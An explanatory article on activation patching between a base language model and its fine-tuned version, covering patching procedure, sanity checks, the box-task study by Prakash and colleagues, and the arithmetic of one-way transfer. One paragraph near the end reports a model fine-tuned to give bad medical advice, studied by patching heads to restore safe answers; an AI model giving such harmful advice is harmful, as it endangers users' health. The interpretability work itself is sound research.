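# Activation patching between a base model and its fine-tuned version, and how to read patches that do not transfer

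## What activation patching measures, and what a base model shares with its fine-tuned version

Activation patching identifies which parts of a neural network's internal computation produce a given output. A researcher runs the network twice, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. The technique is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. In most studies, both runs use the same model on different prompts. A later variant copies states between a base model and a version of it fine-tuned by further training. Copying in one direction between the models often changes the output, while copying in the other has little or no effect. How to interpret this asymmetry depends on what patching measures within a single model and how much the two models have in common.

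### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) mention in *PatchLens*, which describes a browser tool for teaching patching to non-experts. Each token becomes a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and a stack of layers then updates that vector step by step. Each layer adds its result to what is already there. Researchers call the running vector at one token position the residual stream. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the work of one layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

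```
Z' = Z  + Attention(Norm(Z))
Z" = Z' + FeedForward(Norm(Z'))
```

Z holds the residual stream at every position, one row per token, and Norm rescales each row to a standard size.

Attention, which consists of many heads working in parallel, is the only step that moves information between positions. At each position, a head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses those weights to average the values, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Because later positions never influence earlier ones, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. A new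 token gets information from the preceding text only through that cache.

The feed-forward block (MLP in most papers) processes each position separately. It contains thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the vector at that position and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Patching experiments usually track a single number, commonly the logit margin, which is the score for one next token minus the score for a chosen alternative, such as "Rome" minus "Paris". When several measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit margin most. Components add to the residual stream,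 so each contributes a roughly fixed amount to the margin. Their effect on probabilities is less even. A component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

### One model, two prompts

Lincroft and colleagues explain ordinary patching with two prompts about landmarks. The model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the internal states, then runs the Colosseum prompt unchanged to record the normal output. In a third run, the researcher uses the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites the state at one layer and one token position with the saved one, and the remaining layers compute from there. When Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 state at "Tower" into the same layer of the Colosseum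 run, the answer changed from Rome to Paris.

The size of the change matters as well as whether the answer flips. If, for example, the margin of Rome over Paris is +6 in the Colosseum run, −4 in the Eiffel Tower run and −3 in the patched run, the copied state has moved the margin by nine of the ten units that separate the two prompts. Repeating the patch at every layer and position shows where the model holds the difference between them.

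Activation patching locates only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. The prompts share most things, including their language and the fact that the answer is a location, and a component that handles what they share will not show up, even if the model depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda use this to choose what an experiment traces. Pairing the Colosseum with the Louvre traces the landmark. Pairing the English sentence with an Italian one traces where the model stores the language of the prompt, and pairing "in the city of" with "in the country of" traces which property of the landmark the model retrieves. Patching between two models is appealing for the same reason. If a base model and its fine-tuned version are given the same prompt, the only remaining difference comes from the fine-tuning.

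A researcher also has to choose whether to copy the whole residual stream at one position, the output of a feed-forward block or of one attention head, or a single neuron. A residual-stream patch includes everything the earlier layers computed at that position, so it is likely to have an effect but gives little information about where the effect began. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with such coarse patches and then moving to finer ones.

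### Denoising and noising

Often one run shows a behaviour of interest and the other does not, unlike in the landmark example, where neither prompt is the "right" one. Researchers call these the clean run and the corrupted run. Denoising copies a clean state into the corrupted run, and noising copies a corrupted state into the clean run. In the terms Heimersheim and Nanda use, denoising tests whether the clean state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the state it replaces is necessary to maintain it.

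A state that passes one of the two tests can fail the other, even in a very small circuit (a set of components that together perform some task). Heimersheim and Nanda consider three components, A, B and C, where C computes its value from A and B, and only C affects the output directly. Here, 1 denotes a component in its clean state and 0 denotes a corrupted one.

In the first kind of circuit, C is 1 only if A and B are both 1. Both are 0 in the corrupted run. Denoising A changes it to 1, but B is still 0, so C stays at 0 and the output does not change. The same happens when only B is denoised, so the two results would suggest that neither part matters. In the clean run, A and B are both 1, and noising either one changes C to 0, which suggests that both matter.

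Now suppose C is 1 if at least one of A and B is 1. Denoising either A or B in the corrupted run switches C on. Noising only one of them in the clean run leaves C at 1, because the other is still 1, so here noising is the test that misses both. Patching C itself works in either direction in both circuits. Real transformers contain both arrangements. A later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like the first circuit, and redundant backup heads behave like the second.

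So the effect a patch measures always depends on both the copied state and everything else the second run supplies.

Another toy example from the same guide shows how this affects the search for a behaviour's origin. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head in the first layer copies the information "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising picks out the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, since corrupting any of them breaks the completion. Denoising picks out only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps and restoring it is enough to recover the completion. A successful denoising patch may therefore be downstream of where the behaviour starts.

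Experiments do not always patch in both directions. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched only clean states into corrupted runs and left the comparison with the reverse to later work. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) reports a similar gap in patching between models. The earlier studies it reviews that replace cached keys and values either copied them from the base model into the fine-tuned one or stayed within a single model.

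### How a base model becomes a fine-tuned one

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers in the matrices that the attention and feed-forward steps multiply by. Pretraining adjusts them for one objective, predicting the next token across an enormous body of text, and produces the base model. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but trains on prompts paired with good responses. Preference training uses comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model on these comparisons, then train the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. Other reinforcement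 learning takes its reward from a program. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives unit tests and exact-match checks as examples. Many released models have gone through several of these stages, so "base" and "fine-tuned" can also refer to the model before and after just one of them.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA (Hu, Shen et al., 2021), freezes the pretrained weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, alongside a frozen matrix W, so that the model computes with W + BA. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. In the standard set-up, B starts at zero, so training starts from exactly the pretrained model (*Learning Rate Matters*, 2026).

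### Why the two models' states can be compared

Copying a vector from one network into another makes sense only if its entries represent roughly the same things in both, which a shared architecture does not guarantee. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, randomly reordered the 8,960 neurons in one feed-forward block of Qwen2.5-1.5B and rearranged the incoming and outgoing weights to match. The block's output stayed the same up to rounding error, but the cosine similarity between its weights and those of the fine-tuned version, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, dropped from about 1 to about 0.002. Patching neuron 500 from the original block into the reordered one would copy its value to the wrong neuron, even though both blocks compute the same function. When two models are trained separately from different random starting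 points, nothing keeps their neurons in the same order.

A base model and its fine-tuned version start fine-tuning as the same network, and training usually moves the weights only a short way. Across eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, Wang found cosine similarities of about 0.99 or more between the weights. The average change, relative to the size of the weights, ranged from 0.6% in Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 15.6% in Llama-3.2-1B. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) found a similar range, 1% to 13%, across seven pairs. It also measured each training stage of one small open model, OLMo 2 1B, separately. Supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by 9.8%, while the DPO and reinforcement learning stages each changed them by less than half a percent.

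The stages also differ in how many weights they change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68.5% to 96% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning or preference training, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. These figures depend partly on how one treats the rounding of stored numbers. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), which uses a stricter allowance for rounding, still finds a larger unchanged share for reinforcement learning (36% to 92%) than for supervised fine-tuning (mostly between 0.6% and 18.8%).

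Closeness in weights is indirect evidence. A more direct check is whether one model's layers can work with the other's states, and an experiment by Wang comes close to this. Wang reset one layer of a fine-tuned model at a time to its base weights and measured how well the resulting model predicted Wikipedia text. In four model families, no layer raised the prediction loss by more than 0.0062 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of that loss), a very small increase. Llama-3.2-1B, the pair with the largest weight change, was an exception at the two ends of the stack, where resetting the last layer raised the loss by about 2.76 nats.

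This assumption fails for some pairs. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math started from Qwen2.5 base weights, but a long second round of pretraining on code or mathematics changed those weights substantially. Wang measured cosine similarities of 0.52 to 0.75 with the base weights, and Altaf, counting only the large attention and feed-forward matrices, measured 0.20 to 0.60. The listed base model can also be the wrong one. Altaf found that the released supervised fine-tuned checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B has a similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model. Its actual ancestor seems to be a mid-training checkpoint published on a separate branch, with a similarity of 0.995. Patching between the fine-tuned checkpoint and the main release would copy activations between models with unrelated weights, so a failed transfer would not be evidence about fine-tuning. Comparing the weights first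 takes a few minutes and would reveal the mismatch.

A small change in the weights can also have large effects, and the size of the change is a poor guide to what those effects will be. Altaf added random noise to the weights of Qwen3-0.6B base, matched in size to the model's real fine-tuning update, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The model with the real update scores 64.5%.

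The two models' internal states are also closer on some text than on other text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) groups text by its properties and compares the average states of a base model and its instruction-tuned version for each property. When the tuned model read text it had not written, the averages pointed in broadly similar directions for every property but one, with cosines of 0.33 to 0.74. When it was generating the text, the cosines were all slightly negative. It is therefore safer to copy states from the tokens of a given prompt than from the middle of the fine-tuned model's own answer.

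The models' shared starting point shows in their mechanisms as well as their weights. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a task in which a model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then names the contents of one. In the base model, Llama-7B, they found 72 attention heads that matched the full model's 66% accuracy. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one without, reached 82%. The same 72 heads, with no adjustment, recovered 89% and 88% of those models' performance. But a search inside the fine-tuned models found larger circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72.

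The sixteen points of improvement still need explaining. Comparing the two models' states will not explain them, because supervised fine-tuning shifts almost every weight and so almost every state. Even a state that matters may not be where training made the change. Sun and colleagues warn that a component can look decisive when it only collects or amplifies a signal from earlier layers. Prakash and colleagues then copied states from the fine-tuned models into the base model, which is denoising with the fine-tuned model as the clean run. Copying in the other direction corresponds to noising. Both are used to find which of the many internal changes produces the change in behaviour.

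## How a patch between two models is run

A patch between models copies internal state from one model, the donor, into another, the recipient, which then produces the output. The patch site is the layer, token position and component where the state is copied. Papers label the two directions differently. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls a copy from the base model into the fine-tuned one "forward" and the opposite copy "backward", while *KV-Cache Patching* uses "source" and "target". Naming each direction by its recipient, as "transfer into the base model" or "transfer into the fine-tuned model", avoids confusion.

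### The procedure

1. Choose the prompts and a metric. The metric is usually one number per prompt, such as a logit margin.
2. Run both models without a patch and score them. The gap between their scores is what a patch could transfer.
3. Run the donor and save its state at the patch site.
4. Run the recipient and overwrite its state at that site with the saved one.
5. Let the recipient compute everything downstream of the site from the new state.
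6. Score the output and compare it with the recipient's unpatched score.
7. Swap donor and recipient, and repeat with the same prompts, site and metric.

Steps 4 and 5 make up a hybrid run, since one model computes the patched state and the other computes what follows from it.

The metric has to be meaningful in both models, and it may not be in a base model, which may not answer questions at all. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a human or an AI had written a German text, and used the log probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human) as the metric. Laubrock left a model out of the statistical comparisons wherever it put less than 30% of its probability on the two answers together.

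In notation, B is the base model, F the fine-tuned model, x the prompt, h the state at the patch site and m the metric:

```
m_B   = m( B(x) )                      base model, unpatched
m_F   = m( F(x) )                      fine-tuned model, unpatched
m_BF  = m( B(x) with h := h_F(x) )     transfer into the base model
m_FB  = m( F(x) with h := h_B(x) )     transfer into the fine-tuned model

share into the base model        = (m_BF - m_B) / (m_F - m_B)
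share into the fine-tuned model  = (m_FB - m_F) / (m_B - m_F)
```

The last two lines define the transferred share. Suppose the margin is 1 in the base model and 5 in the fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned state raises the base model's margin to 4, the share is 75%. If the base state lowers the fine-tuned model's margin only to 4.8, the share in that direction is 5%, and the site shows one-way transfer.

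Sun and colleagues divide by the gap for each prompt and then average, whereas Laubrock computes one sensitivity score over all the texts and then divides once. Dividing per prompt is riskier, because a prompt on which the two models nearly agree has a tiny denominator and can dominate the average. The metric can also be based on an internal state instead of an output. Sun and colleagues measure how closely the state at a later layer matches a direction associated with following instructions.

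The same procedure in pseudocode:

```
function patch(donor, recipient, x_donor, x_recipient, site):
    saved  = run(donor, x_donor).state_at(site)
    output = run(recipient, x_recipient, overwrite site with saved)
    return metric(output)

for each prompt x:
    m_B  = metric(run(base, x))
    m_F  = metric(run(tuned, x))
    m_BF = patch(tuned, base, x, x, site)
    m_FB = patch(base, tuned, x, x, site)
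```

A full search patches the residual stream at every layer and position, which takes 1,600 hybrid runs in each direction for a 50-token prompt and a 32-layer model. Laubrock reduced the number of runs by testing 12 layers per model and grouping the positions into sets, such as the text and the question after it.

### Same prompt or different prompts

The pseudocode takes two prompts because they need not be the same. A same-input patch, in which donor and recipient read identical text, is the design for finding where a change in behaviour arises. The formatting must be identical too, because fine-tuned chat models normally receive prompts wrapped in special markers that a base model may never have learned to use. Laubrock therefore compared the models on the same plain text, and marked comparisons between a base model on plain text and a fine-tuned model on chat format as confounded.

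A same-input patch has nothing to transfer when the two models already give the same answer, as a base model and its fine-tuned version do on facts such as Paris being in France. Du and colleagues instead used a crossed-input patch, in which the prompts also differ. The donor receives a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and the recipient receives a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France". Four worked examples before each statement establish that the answer should be TRUE or FALSE. The patch copies the donor's state to the same layer and position in the recipient. The metric is the log ratio of the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE. If it rises as far as it does when the state comes from the recipient's own run on the true statement, the recipient can use the donor's encoding of the fact.

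Token positions have to line up for the patch to work. Du and colleagues kept only statements with one token pattern, in which the city name takes three tokens and the country name takes one. That left a third to a half of each original dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, 238 pairs about cities remained.

A crossed-input patch can show whether one model can use information that another has encoded. It cannot show on its own where training changed anything, because the prompt has changed too. Failure is also ambiguous. Perhaps the recipient cannot use the donor's version of the fact, or perhaps neither model holds the fact at that site. An ordinary patch within the recipient, from its own run on the true statement, separates the two explanations, and Du and colleagues ran such patches in both models. The appropriate comparisons are therefore different:

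```
same-input:     h_D(x)  into R(x)    compare with R(x) and D(x)
crossed-input:  h_D(x') into R(x)    compare with R(x) and with h_R(x') into R(x)
```

### Patch sites and model stitching

Researchers have copied states between models at five main kinds of site:

- the output of one attention head, or of a chosen set of heads
- the output of a feed-forward block
- the residual stream at one token position
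- the residual stream at a set of positions
- the residual stream at all positions

The patch can also cover just part of a vector, and the choice of part can affect the result. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying the fine-tuned model's coordinates in certain planes (the paper's "Fourier planes") raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a small number of directions in which the two models' states differed raised it to 73.0%, and 16 such directions recovered about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. A researcher who had tried only the Fourier planes might have concluded that the gain does not transfer. However, the successful directions were selected using the difference between the models, which does not explain what those directions represent.

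Patching the residual stream at all positions is the same operation as model stitching, which runs the lower layers of one model and the upper layers of another. Let L stand for a model's embedding and first *l* layers, and U for everything above them:

```
unpatched recipient:      U_R( L_R(x) )
all positions patched:    U_R( L_D(x) )
```

The upper layers take their input only from the residual stream, so when the patch replaces that stream at every position, nothing the recipient's lower layers computed reaches the output. When the patch covers only some positions, the recipient's lower layers still supply the stream at the others. Laubrock uses this relation to combine stitching, which locates a change by layer, with patching at selected positions, which locates it within the prompt.

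The equivalence is exact for the next token. If the model continues generating, a stitched network processes each new token with the donor's lower layers, whereas with a patch applied only to the prompt, the recipient's lower layers process it.

Stitching often involves an extra component, such as a trained map. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) trains one from one model's residual stream to another's, in pairs where the second model can be wider than the first. Researchers can pass the state unchanged between a base model and its fine-tuned version, so that no trained map can add or repair anything. Laubrock checked that this was reasonable by comparing how the two models arrange their states for the same inputs and measuring how well each stitched model predicted 40 texts.

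### Whose weights process the patched state

The donor's weights produce the patched state, and the recipient's weights process it from the patch site onward. The exact site therefore determines which training changes affect the patched state.

| Patch site | Donor's weights supply | Recipient's weights supply |
|---|---|---|
| Head output, before the output matrix | the head's weighted average of values | the output matrix and everything later |
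| Head output, after the output matrix | the head's full contribution to the residual stream | everything later |
| Feed-forward output | the block's full contribution | everything later |
| Residual stream, one position | all lower layers' work at that position | lower layers at other positions, all upper layers |
| Residual stream, all positions | embedding and all lower layers | all upper layers, final normalisation, output layer |
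| Keys and values | the stored keys and values | queries and the rest of the computation |

The two rows for attention heads are easy to confuse in code. Let z stand for a head's weighted average of the values, and W for the output matrix that turns it into the head's contribution to the residual stream:

```
unpatched recipient:        z_R W_R
copied before the matrix:   z_D W_R
copied after the matrix:    z_D W_D
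```

Suppose fine-tuning had changed only W in this one head. Both models would compute the same z, so a same-input patch before W would have no effect in either direction, even though this head accounts for the entire difference between the models. A patch after W would transfer the entire difference. A report that a head's output "does not transfer" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whether the patch was made before or after W. The same choice exists in a feed-forward block, where a researcher can copy either the neurons' activations or the vector the block adds to the residual stream.

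*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) copies each head's activation before the output matrix is applied, at a point that the TransformerLens library calls `hook_z`. One reason is that many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Changing a shared key or value affects every head in the group, whereas each head has its own z.

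After a residual-stream patch, the recipient's later layers should compute new keys and values from the patched state. If the code reuses a KV cache that it filled before the patch, later tokens still get the old information, and the patch appears to do nothing. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) avoids this by replacing the state at all positions and letting the upper layers recompute keys and values. Alternatively, *KV-Cache Patching* transplants the donor's keys and values while the recipient computes the queries. Both models have to process the last prompt token in that method, because it needs the donor's cache entry for that token and the recipient's choice of the first answer token.

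The researcher also has to choose which model's final normalisation and output layer to use. Usually these are the recipient's, as in Laubrock's stitching experiments. With a patch at all positions after the last layer, only those two steps still come from the recipient, so any remaining difference from the donor's output measures how much they contribute.

### Checking that the patch works

The basic check uses one model as both donor and recipient on the same prompt. Copying a state over itself changes nothing, so `patch(base, base, x, x, site)` must return exactly `m_B`. If it does not, the code may be overwriting the wrong place, rounding the saved state or mixing in an old cache.

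Both runs should use the same hardware and numerical settings. For one model, Laubrock's unpatched scores differed by up to 0.10 nats per item between two types of GPU at half precision. Laubrock therefore compared each series of patches only with unpatched runs from the same series.

A self-patch still succeeds if the overwriting step silently fails to run, or if the code saves and overwrites at the same wrong layer. Patching at the two ends of the stack catches the first error and often the second. Replacing only the embedding should leave the recipient nearly unchanged, and replacing the output of the last layer at all positions should nearly reproduce the donor. Laubrock ran both checks using d′, a measure of how well a model's answers separate two classes of text, where 0 means no separation. In 15 of 16 cases, the stitched model's d′ was within 0.05 of the expected unpatched model's,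 and the largest difference was 0.12.

*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) shows why the second check is useful. Chaudhury patched one layer at a time between Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, in both directions, on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The paper describes the effect of a self-patch as "near-zero", but a correct self-patch has exactly zero effect apart from rounding. It also reports that late layers had little effect. If the patch replaced the residual stream at all positions, late layers should have transferred almost the whole gap, so it is unclear what the patch replaced.

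Even a correctly coded patch can have an effect for uninteresting reasons, such as the disturbance to the recipient from replacing many heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* controls for this by patching the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. A second control uses a donor prompt with the same underlying rule but different tokens, to test whether the effect depends on the particular words. The random-head control also works unchanged for patches between models.

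### Prakash and colleagues and the box task

Prakash and colleagues introduced the same-input design for attention heads under the name cross-model activation patching, or CMAP. Their recipient was Llama-7B, which they compared with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on user conversations. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were fine-tuned on the same arithmetic problems, Goat with LoRA and FLoat without it. All four models had to name the object in one of seven labelled boxes, a task on which guessing gives an accuracy of 0.14.

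To find the heads involved, Prakash and colleagues patched individual connections between components within Llama-7B. They collected 90 heads and removed those that added less than 1% to performance, which left 72. They then tested these heads in each model by replacing the output of each head outside this set with its average, while keeping all feed-forward blocks. Faithfulness is the model's accuracy after this replacement divided by the full model's accuracy.

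| Model | Full model | Same 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored 0.01 or less. The 72 heads fall into four groups:

- Five Structure Readers, active at the earlier mention of the queried box label, collect information from the phrase around it.
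- Twenty Position Detectors, active at the label in the question, work out where in the list the right object stands.
- Seven Position Transmitters bring that position to the last token.
- Forty Value Fetchers, also at the last token, use the position to find the object and copy its identity into the output.

The role of the Structure Readers is the least certain, and Prakash and colleagues inferred it from where those heads attend. To identify the roles of the other groups, they changed the object, the label or the position in a second prompt, patched the heads within one model, and tested which change carried over. The groups played the same roles in all four models.

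Prakash and colleagues found a 175-head circuit in each of Goat and FLoat. Each circuit only roughly contains Llama's original 72-head circuit, since 54 of those 72 heads reappear in the same group.

The CMAP experiments ran Goat and Llama-7B on the same prompts and copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from Goat's circuit into Llama, then did the same with FLoat. Vicuna had almost no advantage to transfer. Copying the Value Fetchers raised Llama's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models. Copying the Position Transmitters also improved it substantially.

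Patching the Value Fetchers has the larger effect, but it is weaker evidence about where the improvement arises. These heads put the answer into the last token's residual stream, so copying their outputs comes close to copying the fine-tuned model's answer, and would work even if fine-tuning had improved only the earlier steps. Patching the Position Transmitters is more informative because Llama's own Value Fetchers still have to look up the object. It shows that the base model can use better positional information. Prakash and colleagues do not specify whether they copied head outputs before or after the output matrix, so it is unclear whether the patches included changes to that matrix.

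"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms" runs CMAP only into Llama-7B, with no patches from Llama into Goat or FLoat in the main experiments or the ten appendices. Three findings can still support the conclusion in its title: the original heads account for most of the fine-tuned models' performance, the groups of heads keep their roles, and the base model can use the fine-tuned models' activations. But these findings do not establish that Goat and FLoat need the improved activations. If replacing Goat's Value Fetcher outputs with Llama's lowered Goat's accuracy from 82% to about 66%, Goat's improvement would depend on its own Value Fetcher outputs. If accuracy stayed near 82%, Goat would have another way to get the answer.

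In an appendix, Prakash and colleagues report disabling all the Value Fetchers they had found in each model. Llama's accuracy fell to 0.19, but Goat still reached 0.41 and FLoat 0.51, which gives some reason to expect that the fine-tuned models have another way to get the answer. The researchers suggest that their search missed some heads or that backup heads took over. Disabling heads disrupts a model more than giving them the base model's states, so we can't predict the result of the reverse patch from these figures.

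In another appendix, Prakash and colleagues kept only the 175 heads of Goat's circuit active in the original Llama-7B, with Llama's own weights. Accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77, which closes 11 of the 16 points between the models without any activations from Goat. They speculate that some of the other heads work against the correct answer. Fine-tuning may therefore have improved accuracy partly by reducing this interference, and patches into Llama do not distinguish that from enhancing the mechanism.

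Patching attention heads into a fine-tuned model is practical. *Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a patch for a model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. Its author searched 1,008 sites and copied the activations of 17 attention heads from the original model into the fine-tuned one on the same prompts. Raters labelled the fine-tuned model's answers "safe" on 3 of 36 held-out medical questions before the patch and 27 after it, compared with 30 for the original model. Accuracy on unrelated easy science questions stayed at 100%. In that model, the bad advice depended largely on the altered activations of those 17 heads.

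## What one-way transfer means arithmetically

Patching in both directions gives two hybrid scores. Together with the scores of the two unpatched models, they cover every combination of either model's state with either model's remaining computation. One-way transfer is a statistical interaction between the state and the remaining computation.

### The four combinations

Let Y(s, m) be the score when model s supplies the state at the patch site and model m computes everything else. B is the base model and F is the fine-tuned one. Y(B,B) and Y(F,F) are the scores of the unpatched models, Y(F,B) is the score after patching the fine-tuned model's state into the base model, and Y(B,F) is the score after patching the base model's state into the fine-tuned model. All four scores use the same prompt and metric.

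```
S = Y(F,B) - Y(B,B)    gain from putting the fine-tuned state into the base model
N = Y(F,F) - Y(B,F)    loss from putting the base state into the fine-tuned model

N - S = Y(F,F) - Y(F,B) - Y(B,F) + Y(B,B)
```

S is the effect of denoising, and N is the effect of noising. The last line follows by subtraction. Its right-hand side is the usual definition of an interaction between two changes, which is the amount by which the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. The asymmetry between the two directions therefore equals the interaction, so a study that reports both has one finding, not two.

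Here is an invented example, with logit margins:

| | Base model computes the rest | Fine-tuned model computes the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Base state | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Fine-tuned state | −1.0 | 2.0 |

The unpatched models differ by 4 on the metric. Putting the fine-tuned state into the base model raises the metric by 1, so the transferred share is 25%. Putting the base state into the fine-tuned model lowers it by 3.2, a share of 80%. The interaction is 2.2, or 55% of the gap, which equals the difference between the two shares.

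S and N compare the rows of the table. Comparing the columns gives the effect of replacing the remaining computation while keeping the state fixed. This replacement adds 0.8 on the base state and 3.0 on the fine-tuned state, again a difference of 2.2. Swapping states and swapping later layers therefore measure the same interaction. The gap of 4 is the sum of 1 from the fine-tuned state alone, 0.8 from the fine-tuned remaining computation alone, and 2.2 that appears only when both are present.

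This breakdown also explains why the two shares can add up to more than 100%. Only N includes the interaction. The 80% means that the fine-tuned model's remaining computation, working from the base state, achieves only the other 20%, not that the state holds 80% of what fine-tuning changed.

The same arithmetic appears in causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a treatment's effect that runs through an intermediate variable from the part that does not. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes one component, the mediated interaction, with the same four terms. The treatment corresponds to the fine-tuned weights, and the intermediate variable to the patched state. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, illustrate it with two diseases. Acid reflux inflames the gullet, and the inflammation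 can lead to cancer, but in their simplified account it heals if the reflux stops. Inflammation without reflux therefore has no effect (S is zero), while removing the inflammation from a patient with reflux prevents the cancer (N is the whole effect). In the second example, strong radiation permanently damages the gonads, which causes infertility whether or not the exposure continues, so S equals N.

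*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks the disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so each effect measured separately is zero even though the treatment works. If fine-tuning worked like this, both hybrid runs would score the same as the base model. A researcher who patched only into the base model would conclude that the site does not matter, and one who patched only into the fine-tuned model would conclude that it accounts for everything.

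### What the sign means

The simplest cases have scores of 0, 1 or 2. The table assumes a metric on which the fine-tuned model scores higher.

| Relation between state and remaining computation | Y(B,B) | Y(F,B) | Y(B,F) | Y(F,F) | S | N | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Either one suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Their effects add | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

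The interaction is positive when the patch has a larger effect in the fine-tuned model and negative when it has a larger effect in the base model. The earlier example, with a 75% share into the base model and a 5% share into the fine-tuned one, has an interaction of −2.8. In that example, either the fine-tuned state or the fine-tuned remaining computation was enough on its own to close most of the gap.

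If the interaction is zero, the shares in the two directions are equal, so a site where the effects add can't show one-way transfer. If the metric is reversed so that the fine-tuned model scores lower, every sign flips, but the interaction divided by the gap stays the same, so it is the safer number to compare across studies.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the three relations AND, OR and ADDER gates and studies them inside single models. It proves that noising and denoising each find every input to an ADDER gate but can each miss inputs to one of the other two types, as in the toy circuits of Heimersheim and Nanda. Running both searches therefore sorts the connections by type. In the paper's experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates joined paths with different functions that the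 model needed together.

The sorting is reliable only if both searches are equally strict. If one uses a higher cut-off, some additive connections pass only the other search, and the method misclassifies them as AND or OR. The same error can arise between models. A patch may have a statistically significant effect in one direction but not the other even when S and N are equal, because one is estimated more precisely. Comparing them requires an estimate of N − S with its own margin of error.

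### Why interactions are common in transformers

In a transformer, the interaction has a concrete source. Suppose the patch replaces the residual stream at every position. The later layers receive a state h and add their own output G(h) to it. If we ignore the final normalisation and score all four combinations with the same output direction w, then:

```
Y = w·h + w·G(h)

interaction = w·[ G_F(h_F) - G_B(h_F) ] - w·[ G_F(h_B) - G_B(h_B) ]
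```

The direct contribution of h cancels. The remaining terms compare how much fine-tuning changed the later layers' output when their input is the fine-tuned state with how much it changed that output when their input is the base state. If fine-tuning had only made the later layers add a fixed vector, the two changes would be equal and the interaction would be zero.

If each model uses its own output direction, the formula gains a term, (w_F − w_B)·(h_F − h_B). This term can be large even when the later layers are identical, so a study of those layers should use the same output layer for all four scores.

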